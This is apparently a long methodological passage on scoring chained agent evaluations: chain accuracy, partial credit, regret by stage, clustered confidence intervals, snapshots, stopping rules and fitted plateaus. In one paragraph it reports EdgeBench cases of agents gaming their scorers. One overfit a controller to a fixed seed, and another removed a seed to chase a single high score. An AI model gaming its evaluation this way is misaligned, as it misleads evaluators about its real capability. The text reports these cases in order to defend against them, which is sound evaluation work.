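A chain produces a long record of actions and results, which testers usually want to reduce to one number. They can count the stages an agent solved, count only the chains it solved completely, give credit for milestones within a stage, multiply the stage scores together, add up what the agent earned, or calculate how far each choice fell short of the best one available. These scores can rank the same agents differently, and some don't show the failures the chain was designed to test for.

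### Step accuracy and chain accuracy

*Step accuracy* is the share of stages an agent solves, and *chain accuracy* is the share of chains in which it solves every stage. If an agent solves each of five stages 90% of the time and failures are independent, it solves the whole chain with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If failures are not independent, agents with the same step accuracy can have very different chain accuracies.

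| How failures fall when every stage has a 90% success rate | Chain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No run fails more than one stage | 50 |
| Failures are independent | 59 |
| Half the runs never fail, and the other half solve each stage 80% of the time | 66 |
| A run that fails one stage fails all five | 90 |

Failures often cluster, because some chains are much harder than others. In the command-line chains of Xu and colleagues, nearly all of them five stages long, a step accuracy of 43.6% would give a chain accuracy below 2% if failures were independent, but the actual figure was 21.5%. (Averaging over strong and weak models explains some of the difference.)

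Errors don't always cluster this strongly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about an unreliable partner, such as whether to delegate a job, check the work or take it over. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose correctly in 90.1% of decisions and got all three right in 77.8% of scenarios, compared with about 73% if its errors had been independent. GPT-6 Luna got all three right in 74.7% of scenarios, and independent errors would have given about 75%.

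Errors can also make later errors more likely. Suppose an agent solves 90% of first stages and 90% of stages that follow a success, but only half of those that follow a failure. Its chain accuracy over five stages is still 59%, because a perfect chain contains no failure to recover from. But its step accuracy drops to 85.5%, and raising that to the fifth power gives a chain accuracy estimate of 46%, which is too low. Counting complete chains directly is safer than estimating chain accuracy from step accuracy.

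### What happens as chains get longer

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how small error rates add up over many steps. Their steps are much smaller than the stages of a chain, but the arithmetic is the same. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, then its chance of a perfect run falls to *s* after about

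H = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For an even chance of a perfect run, H is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point can therefore make the longest reliable task ten times longer.

One experiment removes the need for planning or prior knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

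To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. More errors in the history led to more new errors, even in very large models that stayed accurate when the history was long but correct. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

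In another test, each model received many words at once, and its score was the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Both models date from 2025. The test has only one turn, so it doesn't measure how well a model carries a result from one turn to the next.

In later work, whether the error rate rose with length depended on the task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records without reasoning. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code, added two numbers, and flagged codes it had seen before. Errors in recognizing repeated codes rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second, while the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Part of the increase came from the design, because repeats that were 150 or 300 records apart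 could occur only late in a run. The model did not miss more of the repeats that were 5 or 40 records apart as the run went on. A rising error rate may mean that the later steps are harder.

Serval's first scoring program gave each line at most one error label, so a wrong count hid any other mistake on the same line. Serval replaced it with a program that scores each component separately. Labeling each stage of a chain only with its most obvious failure would hide other failures in the same way.

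The experiment also shows how a score can count one error many times. When Serval added 10 to the count in the model's own history, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the true count before each new record, it returned to the right number within two steps in all 20. Scored against the true count, the uncorrected model is wrong on every later line. Sinha and colleagues instead check whether each step correctly updates the previous state, whatever that state was, so they would count the error only once. Both scores are useful, but the second is better for locating the error.

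Current models can also do much better than a simple calculation suggests. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a standard code derived from a text, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. If each call were 99% accurate, about 14% of runs would be correct. With one of the two providers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct (62%), which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. That figure is probably too low, since the discarded runs from the two providers included some aborted during development. Evaluators should report what happened to unfinished runs alongside a chain score, because counting them as failures here cuts the success rate to a third.

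### Partial credit

Chain accuracy gives an agent that fails at the last stage the same score as one that completes no stages. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds partial credit to a strict pass rate. Its 20 programming tasks take experts more than 1,000 minutes each on average. One set of tests checks the new requirements, and another checks that existing features still work. An agent passes a task only if it passes every test in both sets. The *step score* is the share of sub-steps completed. The table gives averages over three attempts per task.

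| Model | Step score, new requirements (%) | All new requirements met (%) | All old features intact (%) | Task passed (%) | Attempts with a step score below 30% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7 | 20.0 | 78.3 | 16.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.1 | 18.3 | 86.7 | 15.0 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0 | 13.3 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 25.3 | 11.7 | 88.3 | 5.0 | 65.0 |

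Claude Opus 4.6's average step score of 50.7% doesn't describe a typical attempt. Only a fifth of its attempts scored between 30% and 60%, while more than a third scored below 30% and another fifth scored 100%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a similar split between runs that go well and runs that go badly off course. It treats the assumption that errors are independent as a baseline, not an established law. When scores are split like this, testers should publish the distribution along with the average.

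Feng and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that agents fail early. This is plausible when each step depends on the one before. But a step score counts only the steps that work at the end, so a late mistake that breaks the whole program could also produce a low score. To find out when the agent failed, the tester would also have to run the tests during the attempt.

The column for old features is also easy to misread. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the best score in that column and the worst pass rate, probably because it changed less. An agent that did nothing would score 100%, because those tests are designed to pass before the agent starts. Partial credit for avoiding damage should therefore appear next to a score for what the agent accomplished.

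A strict score can also change much more than a partial one. When Claude Opus 4.6 received test results and could try again, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 55.0%, but its step score rose only from 50.7% to 63.6%. These figures imply that the tasks it still failed had an average step score of about 19%, so most of them were far from complete.

### Four agents in the depot

In the depot task, an agent ships up to 4 units in each of three stages, and the best total is 38 points. Each of these four agents ships 4 units by North in stage 1.

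- The *perfect agent* ships 2 units by South in stage 2 and 4 by the better route in stage 3.
- The *greedy agent* ships 4 units by South in stage 2, which leaves only 2 for stage 3.
- The *old-route agent* ships the right number in stage 2 but sends them by North, as it did before the prices swapped.
- The *forgetful agent* has lost the notice from stage 1 and picks the worse route in stage 3.

| Agent | Points in stage 1 | Points in stage 2 | Points in stage 3 | Total | Stock left |
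|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12 | 6 | 20 | 38 | 0 |
| Greedy | 12 | 12 | 10 | 34 | 0 |
| Old-route | 12 | 2 | 20 | 34 | 0 |
| Forgetful | 12 | 6 | 16 | 34 | 0 |

One agent failed to plan, one failed to adapt and one failed to remember, but all three earned 34 points and finished with an empty depot, so neither the total nor the final stock distinguishes the failures. If a stage counts as solved when the agent makes the best choice available there, each agent also solves two of the three stages and fails the chain.

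Stage points are misleading in a different way. The greedy agent earns twice as many points as the perfect agent in stage 2 and half as many in stage 3, so it seems to do well in the stage where it made its mistake and badly in the one where it did nothing wrong. Dividing each stage's points by the perfect agent's and multiplying the results is even more misleading, because the greedy agent then gets 1 × 2 × ½ = 1, the same as the perfect agent. A product works better when no factor can exceed 1, as with the target shares in Ye's set-shifting test, but one very bad stage can still bring the whole score close to zero.

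### Regret by stage

*Regret* judges each stage by the opportunities the agent had when it entered and the ones it left for later. Let V*(s) be the best total still available from state *s*, and let *rₖ* be the points the agent earns in stage *k*. The regret in stage *k* is

gₖ = V*(sₖ) − rₖ − V*(sₖ₊₁),

where *sₖ* is the state in which the agent enters the stage, including any new stock, and the value after the last stage is zero.

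All the agents enter stage 1 with 38 points available. They earn 12 and enter stage 2 with 6 units, with which they can still earn 26 more, so their regret in stage 1 is 38 − 12 − 26 = 0. An agent that enters stage 3 with 4 units can earn 20 more points, and one with 2 units can earn 10.

| Agent | Regret in stage 2 | Regret in stage 3 | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 26 − 6 − 20 = 0 | 20 − 20 = 0 | 0 |
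| Greedy | 26 − 12 − 10 = 4 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 4 |
| Old-route | 26 − 2 − 20 = 4 | 20 − 20 = 0 | 4 |
| Forgetful | 26 − 6 − 20 = 0 | 20 − 16 = 4 | 4 |

The regrets always add up to the shortfall from the best total. Written out for the depot, the sum is

(38 − r₁ − V*(s₂)) + (V*(s₂) − r₂ − V*(s₃)) + (V*(s₃) − r₃),

and the values of the middle states cancel, leaving 38 − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃). Reinforcement-learning researchers know the general result as the performance difference lemma, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of its first statements. If chance affects the outcome, the tester should compare the expected values of the agent's choices, as *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) does. Otherwise a reckless choice that happens to pay off can have negative regret.

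Regret is also the same for equally good plans. Shipping 3, 3 and 4 units by the best routes has zero regret, while shipping only 1 unit in stage 1 has a regret of 3 points.

The greedy agent and the old-route agent still have the same regret, 4 points in stage 2. Only the log of routes and quantities distinguishes them, and a tester can use it to calculate how much regret comes from the route and how much from the quantity. Shipping the same quantity by the best route would not change the greedy agent's score, so all 4 points come from the quantity. The same change would gain the old-route agent 4 points, so all its regret comes from the route.

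This division is less clear for an agent that makes both mistakes. Shipping 4 units by North in stage 2 earns 4 points and leaves 10 for later, so the regret is 26 − 14 = 12. Correcting either the quantity or the route alone recovers 8 points. Whichever mistake the tester corrects first therefore appears to account for 8 points of the regret, and the other for the remaining 4. Reporting separate losses for planning and adaptation would be misleading here unless the report also states which mistake was corrected first.

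The depot's log is easy to read because it contains only routes and quantities. In more open tasks, someone has to interpret what the agent was doing. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs and used an LLM to sort the failures into seven types, such as planning errors and forgotten constraints. On a sample of 40 runs, the LLM's agreement with human labels was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The human annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.61, so the labels are partly a matter of judgement. A run can also have several labels, so the shares of the failure types needn't add up to 100%.

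Two recent tests use regret to measure things that success rates don't show. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026), an agent may travel back in time to change an event, but it can't change anything it has already read about. In one of the 60 stories, reading a certain photo first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%. That step has a regret of 70 percentage points, even if the agent gets lucky and succeeds. In the 30 stories with such a trap, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 91% for the best possible policy. For this model and two others, at least 97% of the regret came from reading records rather than from what they did afterwards.

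Chu and Huang's results show why the size of an error matters. Chu and Huang divide each regret by the difference in value between the best and worst choices available at that point, then average these ratios.

| Model | Correct decisions (%) | All three correct (%) | Average normalized regret (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0 | 96.9 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2 | 81.5 | 3.72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0 | 74.7 | 2.96 |
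| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1 | 77.8 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 62.3 | 6.68 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0 | 56.5 | 5.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 58.3 | 7.99 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash made fewer but worse mistakes than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and its average regret was about three times as high. Some mistakes hardly matter. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would save them only about 0.05, in a task with a total expected cost of about 10. Step accuracy counts this mistake the same as a disastrous one. Normalizing regret makes tasks with different units comparable, but the normalized regrets no longer add up to the total shortfall, so the original figures are worth keeping too.

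### What the best score assumes

Regret depends on what the tester assumes an ideal agent would know. The regrets in the depot are measured against an ideal agent that knows the prices have swapped.

Now suppose the swap is hidden and the agent has no reason to expect it. A sensible agent starts stage 2 by shipping one unit by North, expecting 3 points, and gets 1. It switches to South and earns 3 points for the second unit. Its total is 12 + 4 + 20 = 36, and that is the most a tester can fairly expect, because the first unit had to reveal the change. Measured against 38, this agent would have 2 points of regret for something it couldn't have known. (An agent that tried South first for no good reason would get 38, but that would be luck.)

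The fair maximum also depends on how often the agent gets feedback. If the agent had to commit all its units before seeing any earnings, its best reasonable choice would be to send both by North, for a total of 34. The old-route agent would then have made no mistake, and stage 2 would not test adaptation.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) makes the general point that the best attainable value depends on both the information and the actions that the ideal player is allowed. A tester can report two limits, one for a player that knows everything and one for a player that knows only what the agent could have learned. In the depot, these limits differ by 2 points because the swap is hidden, and any further loss is due to the agent.

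The same choice affects how a tester scores lost notes. The calculation for the forgetful agent assumes that it still has the notice in stage 3, so the whole 4-point loss appears there. If the state includes the agent's notes, its 4 units are worth an average of 18 points once the notice is gone, rather than 20. The tester then assigns 2 points of the loss to the stage where the agent lost the notice, and the other 2 to an unlucky guess. To score it this way, the tester has to know when the agent lost the notice.

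The maximum that an agent is scored against can depend on the agent itself. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) compares a seller's profit with what it could have earned by knowing every customer's preferences. A strong seller makes its competitors cut their margins, which lowers this maximum and makes the seller's own result look better. The paper therefore also calculates the maximum against a typical set of competitors that is the same for every model.

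### Reliability over repeated runs

An agent may solve a chain once and fail it the next time. The usual figure, *pass@1*, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With several attempts, a tester can also report how often at least one succeeds, or how often all of them do. If each of three attempts has an independent 50% chance of success, these figures are 87.5% and 12.5%. The at-least-one rate is useful when someone can check the attempts and keep the best one, and the all-succeed rate is useful when every attempt has consequences.

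In a 2026 comparison of reliability across task lengths, ten open-weight models attempted 396 tasks three times each in two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in all. In the standard harness, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The ranking also changed, with GLM-4.5 Air falling from first on short tasks to fourth on the longest. The comparison also measured partial credit, the point at which an agent's tool calls became erratic, and how much more results varied on long tasks than on short ones.

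A tester can learn most of what the measure of variation shows from the success rates alone. The measure was highest for the strongest models, but pass/fail results naturally vary most when the success rate is near 50%. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93% on the shorter tasks to 83% on the longer ones. That drop alone would make its results vary about 2.2 times as much, and the measured ratio was 2.5.

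The second harness gave agents a notepad and put its contents into every prompt. On the longer tasks, the notepad didn't raise partial credit for any of the ten models, and it lowered the score of two of them by 0.13 and 0.14 (out of 1). Writing notes used up some of the limited number of steps, and the notes helped little because the rules never changed and everything happened in one session. This result is evidence against adding memory where a task doesn't need it, but we can't infer much from it about chains where notes are the only way to carry information forward.

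### Why the chain is the unit

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change with a different sample, but it is too narrow if the calculation treats related results as independent. Stages in one chain are related because they share the agent's history, often including its earlier mistakes. Repeated runs of the same chain are also related, because an easy chain tends to be easy on every run.

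On LongCLI-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of 20 tasks three times. Its 6 passes came from only 2 tasks, so it must have passed both on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 10 of its 60 attempts, spread over 5 tasks. If every attempt had had the same one-in-six chance of passing, it would have passed about 8 tasks at least once. Sixty attempts at 20 tasks are therefore less informative than attempts at 60 different tasks would be, and the gap of one attempt between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex is almost no evidence of which is better.

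A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each chain contributes *m* results whose correlation is ρ, the interval is wider than the independent one by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 stages, spread over 20 chains of five. If the stages are independent, the interval is about ±6 percentage points. If stages in the same chain have a correlation of 0.48, the interval is 1.7 times as wide, or about ±10 points. If every chain either succeeds or fails as a whole, it is ±13 points. The 0.48 comes from *ClawsBench* (2026), where it is the correlation between repeated attempts at the same office task, so the correlation between stages of a chain could well be different.

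Others have found corrections of similar size. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which used fifteen tasks with five attempts at each, found that intervals based on single attempts should typically have been about 1.5 times as wide. The documentation for *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing model evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases in which the correct standard error is more than three times the naive one.

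The usual remedy is a *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Draw chains at random from the test, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep every run and every stage that belongs to each chain drawn.
3. Calculate the score again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) does this even for scores on particular kinds of turn, drawing whole data-analysis tasks and keeping all the relevant turns in each. Chains made from one template are related too, so the tester should draw templates instead, as Chu and Huang do with the 74 templates behind their 324 scenarios. To compare two agents, the tester should run both on the same chains and calculate the difference within each chain drawn, so that differences in difficulty between chains largely cancel.

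Running the same chains more often reduces only part of the uncertainty. Suppose the chance of success averages 50% but varies between chains with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 runs, a tester who runs 10 chains ten times each gets a standard error of about 10 points. Running 50 chains twice each lowers it to about 6. Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs, but adding new chains improves the estimate of the average more. Repeated runs of a single chain can't show how the agent would do on another.

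Even a correct interval may not cover every source of variation. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports two runs of an unchanged agent on the same customer-service tasks, three days apart. The average success rate didn't change, but the interval for the difference ran from about −7 to +7 points. The researchers therefore treat differences of a few points on those tasks as ordinary variation between runs, even when an interval seems to rule that out.

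## Making the final state comparable across agents

A tester who compares two agents at the end of a chain usually wants to know which one ended up in the better position. A working definition of a run's *final convergence state* is the state it reaches when further steps no longer change anything that counts towards the score. The term has no agreed meaning in research on agents, and most tests score whatever state the run is in when it stops.

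The final state of a run is often not settled. An agent may submit work it could still have improved, or run out of time in the middle of a repair. Whether a state is settled also depends on what the score counts. If only shipments earn points, a depot agent that keeps tidying its notes after the last shipment has settled.

Four things make final states hard to compare:

- Agents enter the last stage from different states. In the depot, the greedy agent enters stage 3 with 2 units and the perfect agent with 4, so they don't face the same task.
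- Agents stop at different times. One may hand in its work after an hour while another uses all twelve.
- Agents can reach different ends that are equally good, such as two correct repairs of the same program.
- Some runs never settle. A simulated shop keeps buying and selling for as long as the test lasts.

### Checking properties instead of an exact state

The strictest way to score a final state is to compare it with a reference state prepared in advance. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, does this in all 507 of its cases. The agent may take any sequence of steps, but the company's records must match the reference state at the end. In 30 cases, a written rubric also covers something that isn't visible in the records. Comparison with a reference state works well when only one outcome is right, such as a particular refund on a particular order.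 In a task with several good outcomes, it would fail agents that reached one other than the reference.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) checks properties of the final state instead. For a travel booking, the final state must contain exactly one valid outbound ticket, one valid return ticket and one suitable hotel stay, all within budget. Any itinerary with these properties passes. The scorer reads the final state and the event log, and ignores the agent's account of what it did.

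The drawback of this approach is that someone has to think of every property. If a check omitted the word "exactly", an agent could book three hotels and pass. Some properties also depend on how the agent reached the final state. *BizAgentBench* (2026) therefore requires the right outcome, proper execution and no prohibited side effects. If a company must keep a cash reserve, the scorer needs the balance after every relevant change, because the balance could fall below the reserve and recover by the end.

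A final check can also reward an agent for a stage in which it did nothing. In the Minecraft test by Song and colleagues, an agent passes a stage with zero steps if the stage's conditions already hold when it arrives. That seems fair if the agent made the required item earlier because it expected to need it, but not if the item came with the starting equipment. Running the check at the start of each stage as well as at the end would at least identify stages passed this way.

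*AgentSkiller* (2026) compares the changes an agent made with the changes in a reference solution, both measured from the initial state, because records often contain randomly generated identifiers that never match. In a chain, the same method would exclude from the comparison whatever the agent inherited from earlier stages. The tester could then judge the last stage on its own, but would no longer see how earlier mistakes affected the final result.

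### Starting the last stage from the same place

Dividing an agent's result by the best result it could still reach adjusts for different entry states, but it can hide planning failures from earlier stages. In stage 3 of the depot, the greedy agent could reach only 10 points because it had shipped too much in stage 2, while the perfect agent could reach 20. Both earned the most they could, so both score 100%.

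A tester can instead start every agent's last stage from the same saved state, or *snapshot*. The table compares the two ways of starting, using a snapshot with 4 units in stock.

| Agent | Stage 3 from its own state | Share of the best reachable | Stage 3 from the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Greedy | 10 | 100% | 20 |
| Old-route | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Forgetful | 16 | 80% | 16 |

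When the agents start stage 3 from the snapshot, only the forgetful agent falls short. The greedy agent's result rises from 10 to 20, so it can do stage 3, and its earlier low result came from the state it arrived in. Neither start reveals the old-route agent's mistake, because that agent entered stage 3 with the right stock. The mistake shows up only in the regret for stage 2.

The agents need to keep their own notes when the tester replaces the stock. If the snapshot came with a handover note naming the better route, the forgetful agent would earn 20 like the others. It can be hard to separate the environment from the notes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Beyond Final Scores* when they tested how much agents rely on experience from earlier in a run. They saved each agent's half-finished solution and continued it twice, once normally and once with a fresh agent. Some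 models had recorded their findings as comments in the program, so Li and colleagues had to delete the comments along with the conversation and the notes.

They then compared the next version that each copy saved. Experience raised that version's score for six of seven models, by 0.036 to 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.013 lower with experience, mostly because a few of its experienced copies saved unfinished work that scored zero. Comparing only the next version prevents the fresh copy from relearning what it lost, but penalizes an agent that saves its work halfway through a change.

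Each model in that experiment continued its own solution, so the experiment compares experience with no experience and doesn't put the models on an equal footing. To compare models, the tester has to give them all the same snapshot, but a model may work better with code in its own style than in an unfamiliar one. The choice of snapshot also affects the size of the differences. If the forgetful agent started from 2 units instead of 4, it would lose only 2 points. Using several snapshots helps with both problems, but each one adds another set of runs.

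### Rescaling between a floor and a ceiling

Raw totals from different chains aren't comparable, because some chains offer more points than others and some give points away. A tester can rescale a total as

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the best possible total and the floor is what a very simple agent would earn.

Suppose the simple agent ships as much as it can in every stage and picks routes at random. It ships 4 units in stage 1 at an average of 2 points each, 4 in stage 2 at the same average, and its last 2 in stage 3 at an average of 4.5, for a total of 8 + 8 + 9 = 25. A total of 34 then becomes (34 − 25) / (38 − 25), or about 0.69. Dividing 34 by 38 would give 0.89, which would overstate the agent's performance because the random agent would get 0.66 on that scale.

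The floor can also change how two chains compare. In the version of the depot that can ship 6 units in stage 1, the best total is still 38, but the random agent earns only 20 because it has nothing left for stage 3. A total of 34 rescales to 0.78 there. The three flawed agents in the original depot all get 0.69. Rescaling puts different tasks on one scale, but it doesn't separate agents with equal totals on the same task.

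Rescaling works badly when the floor and the ceiling are close together. If the tester rescaled stage 3 alone from each agent's own entry state, the greedy agent would have a floor of 9 and a ceiling of 10, so sending a single unit by the wrong route would lower its rescaled score from 1 to 0. The perfect agent, with a floor of 18 and a ceiling of 20, would drop from 1 to 0.5 for the same mistake.

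For most real tasks, nobody knows the best possible result. Li and colleagues used 36 research and engineering tasks, each with a working but deliberately poor starting solution and an expert's solution, and scored the agent's result against both. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses, for some purposes, the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the same task. That percentile can change when new models are added, so testers should publish the raw scores too.

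### Random draws and budgets

Two agents in the same simulated market may meet different customers, and the luckier one may look better. The usual remedy is to give all agents the same random draws. The tester has to tie each draw to an event, such as demand on day 40, rather than to the order of the agent's calls. Otherwise one extra call would shift every later draw, and the agents would face different markets.

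Agents can exploit random draws that stay fixed, though. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance Seed test of day-long agent runs, describes a case from the development of its tasks. An agent had to teach a simulated two-legged robot to walk, and the scorer always used the same random seed. The agent's controller scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. In another case, a dungeon game, an agent exploited variation instead. It removed a fixed seed from its own program because more variable results gave it a better chance of one very high score. Its best of 311 submissions scored 1,501, while its average was 484. Scoring every agent on the same set of hidden seeds protects against the first trick, and reporting the average along with the best score exposes the second.

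A budget can be a number of steps, a period of time or a sum of money, and each favours different agents. A step limit suits an agent that does a lot in each step. Under a time limit, the result also depends on how reliably the provider's servers respond. EdgeBench's runs with GPT-5.4 had many more service interruptions than those with GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. EdgeBench treats these interruptions as a fair part of the test because a deployed agent would face them too, but they don't reflect the model's judgement.

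How the agent may spend its budget can also affect its score. With 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts.

### Deciding when a run has settled

A simple stopping rule ends a run when the score hasn't changed by more than a small tolerance for *m* steps. Some runs would never meet this condition, so the rule also needs a hard limit. Similarly, the loop in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) can stop early if the answer has stopped changing, and it never runs past a maximum number of rounds.

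Choosing *m* is difficult because progress often comes in jumps. In one EdgeBench run, GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours reconstructing the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved that score noticeably. If improvements came at random at that rate, a rule with *m* = 20 would have about an 85% chance of ending such a run too early, and a rule with *m* = 40 about a 13% chance. The longer rule is safer, but every run that has settled needs 40 more submissions before it ends.

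Measuring *m* in submissions also treats agents unequally. On Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged about ten scored versions per run and Gemini-3.1-Pro between two and three, so a rule requiring five unchanged versions would rarely apply to Gemini. Measuring *m* as a share of the time budget avoids this, though slow tools then use up more of the waiting period.

Zheng and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a quiet spell means a run is finished. They examined 665 runs by seven models on the same 36 tasks, and 1,517 runs by nine models on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks. For the closer FrontierSWE comparisons, they used the 724 runs with complete records. They compared runs by the same model on the same task at the same moment, so neither ability nor difficulty could explain the differences.

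A longer quiet spell made an improvement in the next step less likely. Each doubling of the spell multiplied the odds by 0.92 on the first set of tasks, which could be chance, and by 0.74 on FrontierSWE. The spell's length had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement, which depended on how far the run was behind the same model's other runs. A run 10 points behind improved by 6.5 or 8.7 points more, depending on the set of tasks. A tester should therefore be slower to call a run settled if the model's other runs have done much better.

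An agent's own decision to stop is even weaker evidence of convergence. Agents ended 66% of the runs on the first set themselves, typically after about a third of the allotted time. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended early. Agents tended to stop just after handing in a version, whether or not it was an improvement. Zheng and colleagues looked at runs that had been within 5 points of a stopped run and had carried on. These gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline on the first set and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Nobody made the stopped agents continue, so they might not have gained as much, but a voluntary stop doesn't show that a run has converged.

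Early stopping can reverse a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each typically used 21% of the time available. They ranked sixth and seventh of seven models by gain per hour allowed, but first and second by gain per hour worked. Gain per hour worked favours agents that stop early, because progress is usually fastest at the start. However, the two models still ranked first and third over the same early part of the budget, so they did work quickly.

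Making agents continue can also make their work worse. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that write a working script, notice a small formatting flaw and break the script while trying to fix it. Keeping the best version so far, as Zheng and colleagues recommend, protects the score from this. That works when the agent can submit an earlier version, but it can be misleading in a chain of stages, because the agent has to continue from the state it actually left. For example, a depot can't ship units that it had yesterday but no longer has today.

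A tester who has recorded the whole run can apply a stricter test afterwards. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies such a test to model training, looking for the earliest point that meets two conditions. The score must change very little over the next tenth of the run, and the best later score must be only slightly higher. The second condition rules out a plateau followed by a breakthrough. Because the test depends on later scores, the harness can't use it to decide when to stop, but the tester can use it to measure how often the live rule stopped too soon. This requires some runs that continue to the hard limit regardless of the live rule.

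Runs that reach the limit while still changing belong in a separate category. Liu and colleagues count a household-planning run as a failure if it stops finding new constraints, which is reasonable when the agent is only repeating known mistakes. In an open-ended task, a run that is still improving at the limit has neither failed nor settled, and averaging it with the others would misrepresent both groups.

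### What a fitted plateau stands for

EdgeBench offers a way to estimate how well agents will eventually perform without running them to that point. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software, formal mathematics and games. Five models attempted each task three times, for 12 hours each time, and the harness discouraged early exits and resumed interrupted runs. The table gives average scores out of 100, based on the best result so far.

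| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 36.5 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

The agents ranked in the same order at 2 hours as at 12, so a tester interested only in the ranking could have stopped at 2 hours. The gaps between their scores were less stable. GLM-5.1 was 3.7 points behind GPT-5.4 at 2 hours and 1.9 behind at 12, though GPT-5.4's service interruptions may have contributed to the change.

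The averages follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the plateau, t_mid is the time at which the average reaches half of it, and β controls how steeply the score rises. The EdgeBench team also ran four models for 28 hours on 80 of the tasks and two models for 72 hours on 18 of them. The same kind of curve fitted all these averages very closely (R² of at least 0.993, where 1 is a perfect fit). Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours of the main runs predicted the remaining hours with a typical error below one point.

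The fitted curve is therefore a good summary of average progress and a useful short-range forecast. The plateau is less certain because no agent has reached it. With a t_mid of one hour and a β of 1, for example, the average would be at 92% of the plateau after 12 hours, 97% after 28 and 99% after 72. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39 for this one, and they can level off at different heights. Even a straight line in the logarithm of time, which has no plateau, had a typical error of only 0.72 points. The data still favour a curve that levels off, because the S-shaped curves had smaller errors than the straight line.

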